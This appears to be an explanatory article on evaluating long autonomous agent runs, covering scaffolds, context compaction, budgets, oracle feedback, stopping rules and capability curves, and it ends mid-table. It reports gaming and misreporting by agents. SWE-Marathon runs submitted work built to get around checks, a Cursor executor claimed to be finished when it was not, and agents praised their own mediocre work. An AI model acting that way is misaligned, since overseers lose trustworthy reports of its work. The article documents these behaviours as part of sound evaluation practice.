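# Evaluating long autonomous reasoning runs by language models

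## What a long run is and how a scaffold keeps it going

Language models answer most questions in seconds, but they can also work on one task for hours, days or weeks without human direction. Software around the model makes this possible by running its commands, storing its notes and sending it back to work whenever it stops. Companies and researchers use such runs to write large programs, prove theorems and find out what a new model can do. Evaluating a run means determining how valuable its result is and what produced it.

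Early in 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic set sixteen copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The compiler had to handle the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which is a hard target. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the copies worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of code that can build a bootable Linux for three kinds of processor and that pass 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, the compiler calls GCC, the standard free compiler, for one stage of booting on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The code it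 generates with every optimization on is also less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off.

### The basic terms

A **token** is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. **Inference compute** is the computation a trained model uses to work on a task, rather than the computation used to train it. Evaluators usually measure inference compute by counting tokens. **Reasoning tokens** are the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer, before the answer itself.

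The **context window** is the longest text a model can read at once. The text in it at a given moment is the context. In a coding task, according to Anthropic's guide to its coding tool Claude Code, the context consists of every message, every file the model has read and the output of every command.

A **run** is one attempt at a task from start to stop. The **scaffold**, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tools, stores its notes and controls when the model continues or stops. A model working inside a scaffold is an **agent**. A **budget** is the evaluation's limit on the tokens, money or time a run can use.

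Limits can apply both to single model calls and to whole runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens for each model call and between 5 and 30 million tokens of all kinds for each run on their five main benchmarks. In Carlini's project, the average session used about a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens, and cost $10. The scaffold joined many sessions of that size into the two-week run.

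### The loop

The simplest scaffold alternates between acting and observing. *ReAct* (2022) set out the pattern, and its name, from "reasoning" and "acting", has stuck to scaffolds of this type:

1. The scaffold sends the model its context: the task, a description of the tools, and the history so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then either a tool call (a command to run, a file to open) or a final answer.
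3. The scaffold carries out the tool call and adds the result to the context.
4. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or the budget runs out.

On two benchmarks of factual questions, with Wikipedia as the tool, this method beat models that only acted and was competitive with models that only reasoned. Combining it with pure reasoning gave the best results. The loop is still in use, and McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in their main experiment with a version of it.

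The model keeps nothing between calls, so every call sends the whole context again, and the resulting bill surprises people at first. Suppose the context starts at 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,500. After 50 turns it holds 130,000 tokens, but the 50 calls have sent about 3.3 million in total. This is largely why Carlini's agents read fourteen times as many tokens as they wrote.

Information can be lost between the tool and the context. A test suite may print thousands of lines, most of them useless, and all of them take up room in the context. Carlini had the tests print a few lines and write the rest to a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find them. The model sees what is in the log only if it opens or searches it. Carlini also found that the model could not tell time and would spend hours running tests, and so added a fast option that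 ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got its own fixed sample, so it could miss a bug it had just introduced, and the project relied on the other agents' samples to cover the remaining tests.

### When the context fills

A model's output quality drops before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall the contents of their context less accurately as it grows, though some decline more gently than others. This happens partly because the models are transformers, in which every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. Models are also trained on fewer long sequences than short ones.

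The usual remedy is **context compaction**. The scaffold has the model summarize the run so far, removes the earlier text and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. With the made-up numbers above, the scaffold would compact about every 50 turns, and a budget of 10 million tokens would cover about three such stretches if it counts every token on every call. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but leave out redundant tool output. The model then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

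The model has to write the summary at turn 50 without knowing what it will need at turn 120. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard details that turn out to matter later, and treats clearing old tool results as one of the safest forms of compaction. Another precaution is to keep a full record outside the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that writes every event to a permanent log and can fetch back any part of it. Compaction then removes text from the context without destroying it, but something still has to prompt the model to look for it.

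A scaffold can also clear the context and start a fresh copy of the model with a written handoff. An engineer at Anthropic found this necessary with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its estimate of where its context window ended, a behavior the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. A reset did, but it used extra tokens, added delay, and lost anything the handoff left out. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show the behavior, so the resets became what the company called "dead weight". A part of a scaffold that helps one model may therefore only cost money with the next, which makes it harder to compare the two under identical conditions.

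### Notes and restarts

Agents can save their progress in files, which remain available after a context ends. Each of Carlini's agents began every session in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with no memory of the project, and spent a lot of time working out the state of the work. The instructions therefore told agents to keep extensive progress files, and agents stuck on a bug would often keep a list of approaches that had failed. Claude also kept notes while playing the video game Pokémon over thousands of steps. It recorded maps and running tallies, and read them after each context reset to continue where it had left off.

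Notes preserve only what the model wrote down. If it didn't record a failed approach, a later session may well try it again. A wrong note is probably worse than a missing one, because a new session has no memory to check it against.

The system running the agent can also fail during a run that lasts days. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the log, the scaffold and the working files shared one container, and when that container failed, the session was lost. If the log is stored separately, a new copy of the scaffold can read it and resume from the last event. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes the general technique. The system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world, and after a crash it runs the program again, skipping the completed steps. This restores the agent's record, but the world may have changed in the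 meantime. In Prakash's example, an agent orders parts for a factory, and the supplier may raise the price after the agent has placed the order. Retrying a call can also repeat an action if the first attempt succeeded but the confirmation was lost.

Ordinary faults can interrupt a run. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, launches about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that these should take about a day, but often need restarts because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ended its own run with a command that killed the process running its loop.

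### Prompts to continue

Models also stop on their own to ask a question, report progress or say they have finished. Carlini dealt with this by running the model in an endless loop. Whenever a session ended, the scaffold started another and gave the model the same instructions to break the problem into pieces, track its work and keep going until the result was perfect.

McFadyen and colleagues used a more controlled method. After each submitted answer, their scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach, up to 999 times. Because a model prompted this way can keep submitting versions of the same answer indefinitely, a second model compared the submissions and ended the run when three in a row were equivalent.

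A model prompted to continue can abandon a correct answer. The study credited each run with its best submission. When runs without feedback were rescored by counting only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. Solve rates did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, because models that found a correct answer stayed with it.

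### Subagents and checkers

A scaffold can divide the work among several copies of the model, each with a clean context. Commonly, a lead agent gives a narrow question to a subagent, which may use tens of thousands of tokens exploring it and then returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This keeps the lead agent's context short, but that context lacks everything else the subagent read and wrote, including any doubts left out of the summary.

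Parallel agents can also interfere with each other's work. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that early attempts at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Carlini's sixteen agents did well while they could divide up hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

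Carlini solved this with an automatic test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled; if it broke, the test could switch more of those files to GCC to narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug. Carlini worked mostly on tests and feedback like this because, in Carlini's view, the checker has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Checkers still miss whatever they don't test, and late in the project new features kept breaking old ones until Carlini added stricter checks on every change.

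When work has no clear right answer, the checker is often another model, and the evidence for this is less encouraging. The Anthropic engineer who studied resets found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate evaluator was easier to make strict, though it took several rounds of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults but approved the work anyway, and it tended to test only superficially. Even after tuning, it missed bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

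### An elaborate scaffold: Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, combined most of these parts in a system that built a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the system's agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that failed along the way, which are more instructive than the line count.

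The first scaffold gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a plan and repeatedly told it to "keep going". The model lost track of the plan, declared success far too early and got stuck on details. The next scaffold used a group of equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file, with locks to prevent two agents from editing it at once. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, so twenty agents produced only as much as one to three would. Removing the locks reduced some of the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the whole project, so agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

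Lin then divided the work among a planner, an executor in charge of carrying out the plan, workers, and a judge that decided after each round whether to go on. This fixed much of the coordination problem, but no round could end until the slowest worker finished. So Lin gave the planning to the executor and dropped the judge. The executor then had about ten duties at once. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself, and claimed to be finished when it was not.

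In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the entire assignment and writes tasks but no code. It can delegate parts of the assignment to subplanners, which can delegate to subplanners of their own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without contact with other workers, and sends back a single handoff describing what it did, any concerns, and any departures from the task. The planner receives the handoff as a new message, which also prompts it to continue. With no human intervention after the start, this system made 10 million tool calls in a week, or roughly 60,000 an hour, and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) per hour.

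Lin achieved that speed partly by tolerating a small, steady error rate. When the system required every commit to be fully correct, one typo could stop all progress while many agents tried to fix it. Lin recommends a cleanup pass before any release, so an evaluator who copies the code at an arbitrary moment may find it broken. Fortune (2026) described the project as buggy and incomplete, and such runs as expensive; Lin says that Cursor never meant the browser for outside use. The instructions called for a browser built from scratch, but the agents used existing libraries for parts they could have written. A later run corrected this by naming the libraries they must not use.

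### How runs became this long

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* recounts that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of inference compute. At such a rate, if ten times the compute adds ten points, the next ten points take a hundred times the original amount. o1's successor, o3, cost about $3,000 at its highest setting for a single puzzle from the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Agents that worked in a loop with tools did not always benefit from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest of their six models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, stopped gaining relatively early,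 while later models generally kept improving towards the limit of 10 million tokens. On a set of hacking exercises, however, all ten models tested, including o3, were still gaining at 50 million tokens. Budgets that would have been mostly wasted on some agents in early 2025 now improve results, which is why people run agents for weeks.

### Three questions about a finished run

An evaluator looking at a run like Carlini's or Lin's needs to know whether the result is real, whether the compute contributed to it, and whether the model, the scaffold or the budget made the difference. Reports tend to lead with how long the run lasted, which doesn't answer any of these questions.

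The length of a run depends mainly on the scaffold. Carlini's loop had no exit, so it would have run just as long if the compiler had not worked. The evidence that the compiler works is that Linux boots when built with it, although that result depends on a call to GCC.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of compute. Carlini's agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks, while the agents that later proved Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion, by Anthropic's count, in slightly less time. Prakash's purchasing agent can run for over three weeks and spend most of them waiting for a manager's approval and a delivery. The length of a run is also different from METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes with a stated probability. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

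Even an accurate token count would not show that the later tokens improved the result. Towards the end of the compiler project, Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, and new features and fixes often broke what already worked. Finding out what the second week added would require measuring what the compiler could do at the end of the first.

The compiler project suggests that both the model and the scaffold mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux, which suggests that the model mattered. But Opus 4.6 was stuck on the kernel until Carlini added the comparison with GCC, which suggests that the scaffold mattered too. The effects of both are easy to confuse with the effect of a larger budget. When the Anthropic engineer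 asked for a video game maker, a single agent produced one whose games did not respond to the controls, while a scaffold with a planner and an evaluator, using the same model, produced one whose games could be played. The second run cost over twenty times as much, and nobody tried the single agent with the same budget.

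## Setting up the run: task, budget, feedback and stopping rule

The two attempts at a video game maker differed in both scaffold and budget, so we can't tell which difference made the games playable. To avoid this problem, an evaluator has to set the task, the budget, the feedback the model gets on its answers, and the stopping rule before the run starts. Changing any of these can change the same model's score.

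### The task

A long run is only informative if more work can still improve the result. If the model usually finishes in ten minutes, or if success depends on a fact that more reasoning can't supply, a week of compute will look useless. On HealthBench, for example, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no improvement from budgets above 16,000 tokens. Checking has to take little time and compute, because it may happen hundreds of times in a run. It also has to be trustworthy, because a model that works for days has plenty of time to find a flaw in a test.

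Rebuilding existing software suits long runs because the original program supplies the correct answers. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organization Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild 25 programs without seeing their source code. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and use some example tests. Its version must print exactly what the original prints on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so a model cannot pass by storing the expected outputs. Epoch AI also scores the new program in a separate sandbox, where there is no original to copy or call.

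MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. Many coding benchmarks stop at around $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the MirrorCode leaderboard allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and 7 days. One run on a large program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, more than twice the leaderboard's time limit. In one of the much shorter runs, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks.

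Strictly speaking, though, the gotree run failed, because MirrorCode requires a perfect score and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The test they missed covered a rarely used command for date annotations. The benchmark's own results, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), include at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% for four more. The number of programs counted as rebuilt would therefore rise from 17 to 21 if the threshold were 99% instead of a perfect score.

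Both figures count a program as solved if any run succeeded, which is generous. At the launch in June 2026, the solve rates were 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI warns against comparing scores in its paper with those on its leaderboard. The paper covers all 25 programs, while the leaderboard leaves out the small ones. The paper's runs had no time limit, and all but those on the large programs had a budget of 1 billion tokens.

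MirrorCode is weaker evidence about other kinds of programming, because few real projects start with a working copy of the finished product to consult. The programs are also open source, so models have probably seen the code in training. Models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to remember, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that memory helped. A reader commenting on *The Epoch Brief* objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which a model can write one at a time. In a comment on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone writing as part of METR said the tasks turned out to resemble METR's existing ones less than hoped.

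*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, covers a much wider range of work. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software, optimization, office work, formal proofs and games. The group looked for tasks with a ceiling that no current agent can reach, and gives partial credit, so a run's score can keep rising for the full 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, but gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours. GPT-5.5 went from 36.8 to 48.4 over the same period.

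Such a score shows when progress happened, which a pass-or-fail result cannot. But a reader can't tell from an average of 51.3 how many tasks the agent finished, or whether the half-finished ones were usable. There is also less evidence for longer runs. ByteDance had the resources to run 80 of the tasks for 28 hours with four models, but only 18 for 72 hours with two.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 large software projects, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language. Its 1,300 runs covered 13 combinations of model and scaffold, none of which passed more than 30% of the time. Runs used 27.2 million tokens on average, although the median was 7.6 million and the largest used 877 million. The time limits are short for work that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Of the 526 failures attributed to the agents, 31% were timeouts,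 so low scores partly reflect the time limits, and the benchmark cannot show how the same agents would have done if given a week.

| | MirrorCode leaderboard | EdgeBench | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 (15 programs, each in two languages) | 134 | 20 |
| Limit per run | 10 billion tokens and 7 days | 12 hours in the main experiment | 2 to 10 hours, by task |
| Runs per task | 3 | 3 | 5 |
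| Time for a human expert | weeks to months for the hardest | 57 hours on average | 40 to 400 hours |
| Score | share of runs passing every test | best result so far, out of 100 | share of runs passing the checks |

An evaluator with a single task can vet it the way Desai and colleagues vetted theirs. They accepted a task only if a human-written reference solution passed the checks and an agent that did nothing failed them. They then made a few pilot runs, typically three, and read the logs to see whether failures came from the agent or from unclear instructions and broken tests. Finally, they had an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work. These steps take far less time than is lost when a broken test is discovered on the sixth day of a run.

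The last precaution was necessary. In 10.2% of the 1,300 runs, the agent submitted something built to get around the checks. Among the most-tested models, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5. The checks caught all 132 attempts, but the audit could only find cheating that left a trace, so the true rate may be higher.

### The budget

A budget that is too small makes a capable model look incapable, and one that is too large means the evaluator pays for hours of unproductive work. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published evidence that hacking evaluations had been using budgets that were too small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets.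 They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

To judge whether a budget is economical, Irregular proposed **cost per success**, which some researchers call cost-of-pass. It is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the cost per success is *C*/*p*, because it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. Here is a made-up example with three budgets:

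| Cost of each run | Success rate | Cost of 100 runs | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10% | $500 | 10 | $50 |
| $10 | 40% | $1,000 | 40 | $25 |
| $40 | 50% | $4,000 | 50 | $80 |

At $5, most runs end before the model has made any real progress, so the cost per success includes the cost of many failed runs. Raising the budget to $10 costs another $500 and adds 30 successes, at about $17 each. Raising it again to $40 costs another $3,000 and adds only 10, at $300 each. Cost per success falls as long as each additional success costs less than the current average, and rises after that. AISI expects the rise because the extra money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, taken a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve. On difficult tasks, both organizations found that cost per success fell and then rose.

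The example assumes that every run spends its full budget. If the scaffold ends a run as soon as it succeeds, only the 60 unsolved runs continue past $10. They cost at most another $1,800, so the total is at most $2,800 and the cost per success is at most $56 instead of $80. Anyone reporting a cost per success therefore needs to include the rule that ended the successful runs.

The budget with the lowest cost per success shows less capability than a larger one would. AISI suggests that finding the lowest point of the curve "can maximise capability estimation without overspending", but in the example that would mean stopping at $10 and missing a fifth of the runs that can succeed. Those are probably the runs on the hardest tasks, which are often the reason for doing the evaluation. The $25 cost per success matters to a company that wants routine bugs fixed. The 50% success rate matters more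 for judging whether a model can break into a network, since an attacker may need to succeed only once and may not mind the price.

A single limit in dollars or tokens also affects some models more than others. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark of rewriting programs in new languages, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 69.8% accuracy and GPT-6.1 Sol at 65.1%. Sonnet 5.5 used 352 million tokens and cost $76 per test, while GPT-6.1 Sol used 19 million tokens and cost $6.51. A $10 cap would let a typical GPT-6.1 Sol run finish but cut off a typical Sonnet 5.5 run early.

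The evaluator also has to pay for repeats. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000 per model. Desai and colleagues put a full round of SWE-Marathon at tens of thousands of dollars. Running too few repeats makes the results unreliable. If the true success rate is 10%, five runs will produce no successes 59% of the time, leaving no cost per success to report. AISI considers its own samples large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to give precise success rates.

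### Feedback during the run

When a model submits an answer, the scaffold can return nothing, a score, or whether the answer is correct, which is called **oracle feedback**. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of oracle feedback on three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six models ran in the same simple scaffold, which let them use more compute through large budgets, context compaction and repeated submission. The tasks came from HealthBench, FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic subjects).

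Each model ran five times on each task under each of two conditions. In one, the scaffold replied "Your answer has been saved" to every submission, whether it was right or wrong. In the other, it gave oracle feedback and ended the run at the first correct answer, except that on HealthBench it reported the points earned. The researchers also reused older results from two sets of hacking exercises, but those runs all had oracle feedback, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

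The table gives the percentage points gained between the first submission and the best one, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | No feedback | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Repeated submission helped on every benchmark, adding from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over the two conditions. Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. With just twelve problems, the FrontierMath test could easily have missed a real effect.

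The number of submissions needed for 90% of the gain also varied. It was three on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and twelve or thirteen on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, it was five with oracle feedback and fourteen without.

The figures without feedback somewhat overstate performance because they use each run's best submission. A small pilot suggests that another model can often identify that submission on some of the benchmarks, which would make up much of the difference.

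Oracle feedback creates a different problem, because each "incorrect" rules out an answer and a model can guess its way through a short list of possibilities. The researchers therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, since a model could answer a question with five options in at most five guesses. The remaining questions still have short answers, and models mostly made many brief attempts at them. Some of the 25.2 points may therefore come from guessing, although the study doesn't measure how much.

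Oracle feedback is realistic when the person using the model would have the same check. A programmer can run the code, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a hacker can see whether the password worked. It is much less realistic for a diagnosis or an open research question, where nobody has the answer to compare with. Using it there measures how well the model searches with perfect feedback, which may be worth knowing but does not predict how the model will do without it.

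Many real tasks fall in between, with a check that covers only part of what matters. MirrorCode gives models a tool that can run the visible tests any number of times, and keeps the hidden tests for the final score. Most SWE-Marathon tasks similarly have visible checks during the run and stricter hidden ones afterwards. Agents often made poor use of the chance to test. Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate testing in 524 of the 526 failures they analyzed, though they relied on GPT-5.5 to classify the failures.

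In *EdgeBench*, agents can test their work locally and submit it to a judge that holds the hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis. This resembles work for a client who comments on each draft. But the benchmark reports the best score from that same judge, so part of a gain may come from fitting the work to the judge or from keeping the luckiest of many submissions. In one 12-hour run, an agent submitted 224 times, despite a required two-minute wait between submissions. A final check on tests that gave the agent no feedback, like MirrorCode's hidden tests, would show how much of the gain is real.

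### What ends the run

A run may end because the model succeeds, declares itself finished, runs out of budget or hits some other limit. The evaluator has to decide whether to tell the model about these limits. Desai and colleagues did not tell agents how long they had. They note that an agent might search, test and tidy up differently if it knew whether it had two hours or ten. Some of their timeouts might have become partial successes or passes if the agents had known when to stop adding features. FrontierSWE, another benchmark of long coding tasks, does give agents the time limit.

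Telling the model its budget is probably fairer when the real user would also set a deadline. But if the model doesn't know its budget, the evaluator can use one long run to measure what it achieves at every smaller budget. A model that knows it has ten hours may spend the first two exploring, so its result at two hours is a poor guide to what it would do with a two-hour deadline.

Turn caps, which limit how many times the model can act, are hard to interpret. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million. Five times the turns used about 34 times the tokens, largely because each call resends the whole context, which keeps growing. Turn caps also favor models that do more work per turn.

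Under a time limit, the result depends on the speed of the machines as well as on the model. While ByteDance was testing GPT-5.4 for *EdgeBench*, the service became less available, which may have reduced the model's progress in the later hours. A token limit would not have counted the time spent waiting. But a time limit is the right choice for measuring what an agent can deliver by a deadline, such as the next morning.

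Timeouts on individual steps within a run should not all be treated the same way. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for any single call to the model and repeated every run that hit this limit, since a stalled call is not evidence about the model's ability. In tasks with tools, they stopped any command after three minutes and sent the model an error message, so it had to find a faster method. This limit is part of the task, and failure to work within it should count against the model. Crashes, like stalled calls, should not. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs and found that 141 had crashed before the agent took a step, so they left these out of their analysis of why agents fail.

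McFadyen and colleagues used a **repetition guard**, which ends a run after three equivalent submissions. It normally compares only the latest submissions made with no commands in between, so running a command resets the count. On FrontierMath, it compares all the submissions in the run, even if the model did calculations between them. The researchers acknowledge that the guard may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others. If it is triggered by mistake, it ends a run that might have succeeded.

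On most of the benchmarks, the guard ended far more of the unsolved runs than the token limit did, so the model often came nowhere near using its nominal budget of 10 million tokens. Evaluators should report the guard along with the budget, because readers will otherwise assume that a failed run had the full budget.

Evaluators rarely report all of these settings. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks they studied, including papers, leaderboards and companies' own reports. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 93% gave no turn cap. Almost half omitted the number of submissions allowed, and more than half omitted the number of runs per task. Some sources may have left out a limit because there was none, but readers can't tell which ones.

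## Measuring performance as a function of compute

Even when an evaluator reports the budget, a single score covers only one amount of compute. A **capability curve** plots performance against the inference compute allowed, so it shows how the model would have scored under tighter limits and whether its score was still rising when the evaluation stopped. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a score that was still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Brown proposed evaluating models with such curves because single numbers obscure trends in both capability and safety.

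### Building the curve

McFadyen and colleagues built their curves from finished runs. They took the best score of any submission as a run's final score, and recorded how many tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as zero below that number of tokens and as its final score from there on. The height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is the average over all the runs, including those still at zero. In symbols, if there are *N* runs and run *i* first reaches its final score *sᵢ* after *κᵢ* tokens, then

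*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × (the sum of *sᵢ* over all runs with *κᵢ* ≤ *t*)

Here are five made-up runs with a limit of 10 million tokens:

| Run | Result | Tokens used at first success |
|---|---|---|
| A | solved | 0.4 million |
| B | solved | 1.5 million |
| C | solved | 4 million |
| D | solved | 8 million |
| E | not solved | none |

The curve starts at zero and rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 1.5 million, 60% at 4 million and 80% at 8 million. Run E stays in the average throughout, so the curve never reaches 100%. With a limit of 2 million tokens, the evaluator would have reported 40% for the same model.

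On a task with partial credit, a run might score 30 points after 1 million tokens and 60 after 6 million. The formula counts this run as zero until it reaches 6 million tokens. Crediting the best score so far would give it 30 points between 1 million and 6 million tokens, which is closer to what someone with a small budget would get. The two methods give the same result for pass-or-fail tasks.

Evaluators usually plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, because gains tend to come from multiplying the budget. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, which gives a straight line on this scale. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains such lines by looking at individual tasks. The number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between runs, so its chance of success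 on that task rises steeply over a narrow range of budgets. That range differs between tasks, so the average over many tasks can rise smoothly even though each task doesn't get steadily easier with more tokens.

### Testing for a plateau

To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

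Here *y* is the score in percentage points and the cap is the largest budget tested. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a rate per tenfold increase in budget. The researchers called a rate below 1 point per tenfold increase "weak remaining growth".

Suppose a model solves 57% of tasks by 5 million tokens and 60% by 10 million. It gained 3 points over one doubling, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens (3/0.301), so the 60% is a lower bound on what it could solve with more tokens. The curve may flatten soon after 10 million tokens, and the test measures only the last doubling, so it doesn't justify predicting 70% at 100 million.

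The threshold of one point per tenfold increase in compute is strict given how little data is behind it. It amounts to only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one success in that doubling adds 0.2 points and leaves the curve below the threshold, while two add 0.4 and put it above. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 runs per curve, a single late success adds about 5.5 points per tenfold increase. This sensitivity may explain the odd results on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. McFadyen and colleagues describe the threshold as a convention, and it is imprecise, so evaluators should report the slope itself with a margin of error.

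More repeats would narrow that margin but take more compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that repeats tasks until the estimate is precise or stops changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. AISI expects it to save fewer runs when an evaluator planned only a few repeats, as is usual for long runs, though skipping a long run saves more compute.

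*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a plateau differently, as starting at the smallest budget that, like every higher budget, gives at least 95% of the accuracy reached with no limit. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest budget tested, 256 tokens, was already enough. This definition works less well for long runs, because nobody knows the score without a limit. If the evaluator uses the score at the cap instead, the model in the example above reaches its plateau at 5 million tokens, because its score there is 57, which is 95% of its score of 60 at the cap. But the model is still gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

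Some curves may not plateau within any budget available to an evaluator. In that case, the common practice of reporting the score at the plateau has no clear meaning, as a METR note on measures of agent capability points out. Evidence on how common this is varies by task. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau for models from every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time. Evaluators may therefore need a larger budget for this year's models than for last year's.

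### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with scores at their own, larger limits. Where published budgets varied, they used the highest as the baseline. The gains in the table are averages over six models and both feedback conditions. The last column, which is not in the study, shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget.

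| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
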